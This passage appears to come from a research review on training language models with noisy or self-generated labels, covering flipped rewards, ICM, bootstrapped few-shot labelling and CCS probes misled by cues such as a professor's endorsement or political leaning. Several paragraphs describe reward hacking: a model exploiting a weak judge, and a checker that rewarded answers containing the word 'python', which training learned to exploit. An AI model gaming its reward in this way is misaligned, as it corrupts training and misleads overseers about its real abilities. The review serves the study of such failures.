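Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five large models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected set.

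Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, a new random draw with a fixed probability decided whether to flip all its test results together. With flip rates of up to 20%, Qwen3 8B's test pass rate stayed within 1 point of its rate with correct rewards. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%.

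Those small losses are less certain than the title suggests. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin of error ranges from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and the test set had only 90 problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the true answers to maths, science and graph puzzles with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, using several Qwen and Llama models. With up to 30% wrong labels, most results stayed close to those with true labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

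| | Wrong labels | Main models | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers, fixed in advance | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Removed labels that were actually right |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random flips, redrawn each time | Qwen3 8B | Started from test results they treated as correct |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most frequent wrong answer, fixed in advance | Qwen and Llama, mostly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | Automatic answer checker only |

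### What explains the conflict

Gupta and Joshi argue convincingly that the first two studies concern different kinds of noise. Flipping every reward on a problem exactly reverses its gradient, so random flips again only shrink the expected update. A fixed wrong answer, however, gives the model the same wrong target every time the problem appears.

The effect of random noise also depends on its structure. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole problems, and 0.864 when they flipped 10% of individual solutions instead. The last score is lower than the simple theory of random flips predicts, probably because their training method divides each gradient by the spread of the rewards.

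Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem, which does no harm. Flipping only one makes that correct solution an outlier. After the division, it gets a weight of −2.6, and the other seven get +0.4 each.

Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of errors by replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether the program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the programs got worse. They did only one run with each judge, but the pattern is consistent with a model learning to exploit a mistake that the judge repeats.

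Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case from arithmetic, in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. This error is shared because the same trick earns a reward on every problem, so training strongly favors the trick. Gupta and Joshi argue that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and repeat such an error, and less on how often the checker is wrong.

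Rahman and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Zhu and Kang. The kind of noise can't explain the difference, because both used the model's own wrong answers. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because Rahman and colleagues' standard run goes through its 2,048 problems about 15 times, while Zhu and Kang trained for three passes.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that Qwen trained on 70% wrong labels still improves on the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it falls short of training on true labels. Both can be true of the same run, and their results at low noise rates are also compatible, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could easily count as "close".

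Cleaning probably explains some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong. If 16.4% of the labels it marked wrong were actually right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a nominal noise rate of 70% would be about 59%. That would help the model somewhat, but not enough to make the noise harmless.

The effect of random noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on a fixed share of the questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, against 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the published evidence may make this kind of training look more robust than it is.

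Some of the apparent robustness could also come from test problems the models had already seen, because a model that has memorised a test can appear to learn even from a meaningless reward. Given the first 60% of a MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

Zhu and Kang's results are harder to reconcile with those of Wilson and colleagues. Majority votes also follow the model's own mistakes, yet the errors they caused were almost unrelated. One difference is that a dataset with only wrong labels contains no true signal to outweigh the errors. Another is that Wilson and colleagues used current labels and stopped after a short run, though majority accuracy was already 7 points behind by then. Measuring the coherence of the errors in Zhu and Kang's dataset would be the most direct way to settle the question, but nobody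 has done so.

### Why some models learn from weak labels

Rahman and colleagues also tested training on very few problems and training without any true labels. They found that the models that coped badly with noise were usually those whose reward reached its maximum early. Their measure is the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value. These are the results on maths after training on only eight problems with true labels:

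| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH problems by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Llama model learned the eight answers quickly but gained much less on new problems. With noisy labels, its reward on maths rose almost as fast when most of the labels were wrong as when all of them were correct. A model can memorise wrong labels as easily as correct ones, but a general method for solving problems mostly produces correct answers. A slow rise in reward is therefore a better sign than a fast one, although the two Qwen models show that more steps don't always mean larger gains.

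A language model judge also found that Llama's correct maths answers often didn't follow from its written reasoning. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety didn't explain the problem.

Wilson and colleagues measured the same Llama model, and their result is consistent with this. The shared part of its true gradients made up 1.5% of their squared length, compared with 2.3% and 2.6% for two Qwen models. By the formula above, wrong labels should misdirect the Llama model more, but the difference is too small to explain the whole gap in robustness.

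Without true labels, most models eventually failed. Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 problems with two rewards, one for matching the majority answer and one for self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from treating every word as equally likely. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra maths training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

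By step 846, this model had learned to give the final answer 0 to unrelated problems, because that answer was rewarded on all of them. In one solution, it correctly worked out that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then answered 0. The model could still solve the problem, whereas in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run the reasoning had turned into incoherent text.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.2-3B more robust by training it further before reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They also trained copies of both this model and the original on 43,500 solved problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution.

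With eight problems or with majority votes, only the copies trained on full reasoning improved substantially. With 70% wrong labels, full reasoning helped only when combined with the extra mathematical text. That combination did best in all three settings. Training on the full reasoning also made the model's answers follow from its reasoning more often.

This remedy is useful, but it depends on true labels. The researchers kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct, so the model had learned from 43,500 checked answers before it began to learn from its own.

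## When the feature a model finds easiest is not the truth

Some tasks are too hard for people to label reliably, such as finding a well-hidden flaw in a large program. Researchers have two main ways to train a model for such tasks. Unsupervised elicitation trains the model on mutually consistent labels that it produced itself. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains the model on trusted labels for an easier task, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to the hard one.

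Both do well on standard tests, sometimes as well as training on true labels. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that they often fail when the model picks up another feature more easily than the truth, such as an expert's opinion or a statement's political leaning.

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the easy labels come from outside the model and are correct, unlike in easy-first self-training. But more than one rule may fit these labels. If most people believe every true statement in the easy set, the model could learn to predict popular opinion, which may be wrong on the hard task.

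### Internal Coherence Maximization

The best-known recent method for unsupervised elicitation comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

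where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the rest of the labelled set, which goes into the prompt as examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". The constant $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

The search works as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
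2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled claims.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the permitted combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
6. Return to step 2.

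The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search accepts fewer bad changes over time. It has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

Wen and colleagues used the finished labels to fine-tune Llama 3.1 models or as examples in a prompt. These are the test accuracies, with true labels as the comparison except in the last row:

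| Task | Comparison labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca; one human label each) | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Five human annotators reached only about 60% accuracy on the blog posts, so the model's labels were much more accurate than theirs. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with human preference labels, though it did worse on maths and code.

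Some of these impressive results are less secure than they look. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency check for TruthfulQA uses the true labels to decide which answers must agree, and this may have inflated the TruthfulQA score. They also ran the published ICM code on Alpaca. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. However, one of Wen's co-authors had independently replicated the original findings with different code and a different model.

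### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of how the model judged poems.

ICM can therefore find a concept only if the model already connects it with the task. When it does, labels that express one concept can work better than equally accurate labels that don't. Wen and colleagues randomly changed labels until they matched the accuracy of ICM's, and the randomly changed labels did substantially worse as examples in a prompt.

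*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same in predicting how people in different countries and political groups answer surveys. On questions from 13 countries, a large Llama model reached 71.7% accuracy with ICM labels as examples and 71.2% with true labels. With labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, it scored about eight points lower.

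This seems to contradict the finding that shared errors do more damage than scattered ones. The likely reason is that a prompt has to show the model which task to do. A coherent set of labels indicates one concept clearly, even if some labels are wrong, while scattered errors make the concept harder to identify. Coherence helps if that concept is close to the right one, but if it is entirely different, coherence makes the model follow the wrong concept more reliably.

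### Self-training inside a prompt

ICM is slow because it recalculates the score after every proposed label. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a cheaper method, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, which is self-training without any change to the model's weights. A few-shot prompt shows the model some labelled examples before the question. The method runs in rounds:

1. Ask the model to label each training question with no examples in the prompt.
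2. Put eight questions and their labels from step 1 into a prompt, and have the model label the training questions again.
3. Put 128 questions and their labels from step 2 into a prompt, and use it on the test questions.

A wrong label in step 1 can still spread, because the model reads it as a correct example in step 2.

On GSM8K, accuracy reached about 68% with true labels but only about 61% with random labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of this gap. Random labels did surprisingly well because the model can learn the form of the task even from wrongly labelled examples.

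Shrivastava and colleagues also tried an easy-first version. From 512 questions, they kept the 64 "true" labels and the 64 "false" labels the model was most confident in as examples for the next round. After one round, this improved accuracy on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. After more rounds, it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three datasets.

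The results differed between datasets because confidence predicted accuracy better on some than on others. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of the first labels was much more accurate than the average label. On the other two datasets, it was only slightly more accurate, so selecting by confidence removed few errors.

Fine-tuning on self-generated labels was less stable. With true labels, accuracy was about ten points higher on large training sets than on small ones. With most of the unsupervised methods, accuracy either didn't improve or collapsed to around 50–55% within one or two passes. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, but the model still didn't benefit from the extra data.

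### A professor, some punctuation and the past tense

All these tests used data in which the truth was probably the most prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues changed that by adding misleading cues to GSM8K. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to say which was better. They added one of three cues to a randomly chosen solution:

| Cue | What they changed | Typical effect on accuracy |
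|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reports that a professor gave this solution's answer | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changes by less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

Most, but not all, methods are affected. The professor is right half the time, so a model that always agreed with the professor would score 50%. If a method that normally scores 80% drops to 70%, the model could be agreeing with the professor on a third of the problems and working normally on the rest.

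Besides bootstrapping, Canavan and colleagues tested linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that calculates a truth score for a claim from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a probe without labels by requiring opposite answers to a claim and its negation. PCA uses the direction in which the internal numbers vary most between a claim and its negation.

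The comparison gives the unsupervised probes an advantage. Such a probe can sort claims into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues used the true labels, which a real user wouldn't have, to pick the better of the two options.

They suggest that the professor cue did more damage than the punctuation cue because it stands out more to the model. This is plausible, but they judge how much a cue stands out partly by the damage it does, so the idea can't yet be used to predict which cues will mislead a model.

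### Politics instead of facts

The next test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for truth and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched leaning better than truth, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions still matched leaning better than truth.

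Part of the reason may be that leaning is often visible in the wording, while judging the facts takes knowledge that the eight-billion-parameter model may lack. A user would see confident answers to a question about facts, with no sign that the answers reflected leaning instead.

The result was similar on comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as they matched the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. Among the methods without true labels for the task, bootstrapped few-shot labelling was the only exception.

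### Lopsided data and questions with no right answer

Training data for a real task may be almost all correct or almost all safe, and without labels nobody would know. CCS and PCA assume a roughly even mix. Before training a probe, both methods group the prompts by whether they end in "true" or "false" and subtract each group's average activations from that group. If every solution in the training set is correct, "true" is always the right ending, so this step should also remove the information about correctness.

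On GSM8K, both methods did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising and didn't explain.

They also mixed GSM8K with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores near the middle. Let $V_M$ and $V_P$ be the variances of the scores on maths and politics, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. Relative confidence on maths is then

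$$\frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2}$$

This percentage approaches 100% if all the political scores are in the middle, and equals 50% if the political and maths scores have the same distribution. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%. If the averages are equal, a value below 60% means the political scores vary more than two thirds as much as the maths scores.

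Some of these methods still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, so good results on maths did not reveal the overconfidence. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had simply learned to tell maths from politics.

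### Many probes and some trusted labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. In one version, each new probe counts positively if it agrees with the combined prediction so far on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but it also lets a feature that many probes share dominate the result.

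The second remedy adds trusted labels from the easy task of judging whether one number is larger than another. One version trains a single probe on both these labels and the CCS objective. Another weights the probes in the ensemble by how well they do on the easy task. A probe that ranks 90% of true-false pairs correctly gets about 20 times the weight of one that ranks 60% correctly.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political-leaning error on the PolitiFact statements but made the toxicity error on the news comments.

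Trusted easy labels did best on a security task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, a probe trained only on the number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model. No other method without true labels exceeded 75%. The probe never trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't mislead it. With the eight-billion-parameter model, it ranked the safe sequence higher only 67% of the time.

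These experiments used only Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but did no fine-tuning, and they constructed several of the conflicts themselves. A stronger model may recognise the truth more clearly, but it may also have a clearer representation of popular human mistakes.

Mahbub and colleagues' newer test covers six models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. ICM recovered most of the benefit of true labels in most cases, but on three of four datasets the weakest model did worse with ICM-labeled examples than with no examples. The test doesn't establish how larger models handle misleading cues, because it puts the examples in prompts and adds no cues like the professor.

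### Why consistency doesn't reveal the error

A labelling based on the wrong feature can satisfy every internal check. Suppose ICM labels 200 claims about 100 maths problems, two for each problem: that the first solution is better, and that the second is. The probabilities here are made up:

| What the labels follow | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of log probabilities | Problems with contradictory labels | Accuracy |
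|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | 100% |
| The professor | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | 50% |
| Nothing (always "true") | 0.99 | −2.0 | 100 | 50% |

The consistency check catches the last labelling but not the second, because the professor backs exactly one solution to each problem. ICM scores the professor's labels higher than the correct ones because the model can predict them more easily. Selecting the most confident labels would also keep the professor's labels, just as it keeps image classifiers' confident mistakes.

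CCS has the same weakness. Let $p^+$ be the probe's probability for a claim and $p^-$ its probability for the opposite claim. The loss is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

which is zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. A probe that gives 1 to whichever claim the professor supports, and 0 to its opposite, also has zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency structure, whether or not they have anything to do with knowledge.

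Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the joint probability of a whole set of answers under the pretrained model, and argue that pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods unlikely. For example, a conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with much of the text the model was trained on.

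They support this with GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, some honest and some deliberately deceptive. A very small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it evaluated each one separately. But the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped predict each other, so lies that look convincing separately can be hard to keep consistent.

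This argument works well against arbitrary falsehoods but less well against trusting a professor or repeating a common misconception, since ordinary text contains plenty of both. Qiu and colleagues prove only that a pretrained model gives the best value of a particular lower bound on accuracy, and leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the right answers. Their historical example is the defence of slavery, which they say became incoherent in the face of new ideas such as universal human rights, so on their account the correction came from outside the original set of beliefs.

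In one case from Mahbub and colleagues' survey data, the more coherent labels were less accurate. ICM predicted Nigerian opinions poorly. The researchers split the questions into four parts, replaced the label the model was least sure of in each part with the real survey answer, and ran ICM again. With these four true labels, test accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%, while the coherence score fell.

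The choice of questions seems to matter, because labelling random ones gave only 42%. But Mahbub and colleagues selected Nigeria because its first result was poor, and they used a single random seed, so part of the gain may be luck. Their rule also uses the true labels on questions where the model is unsure. If the model had confidently given a professor's answer to every question, the rule would not have favoured the questions where the professor was wrong.
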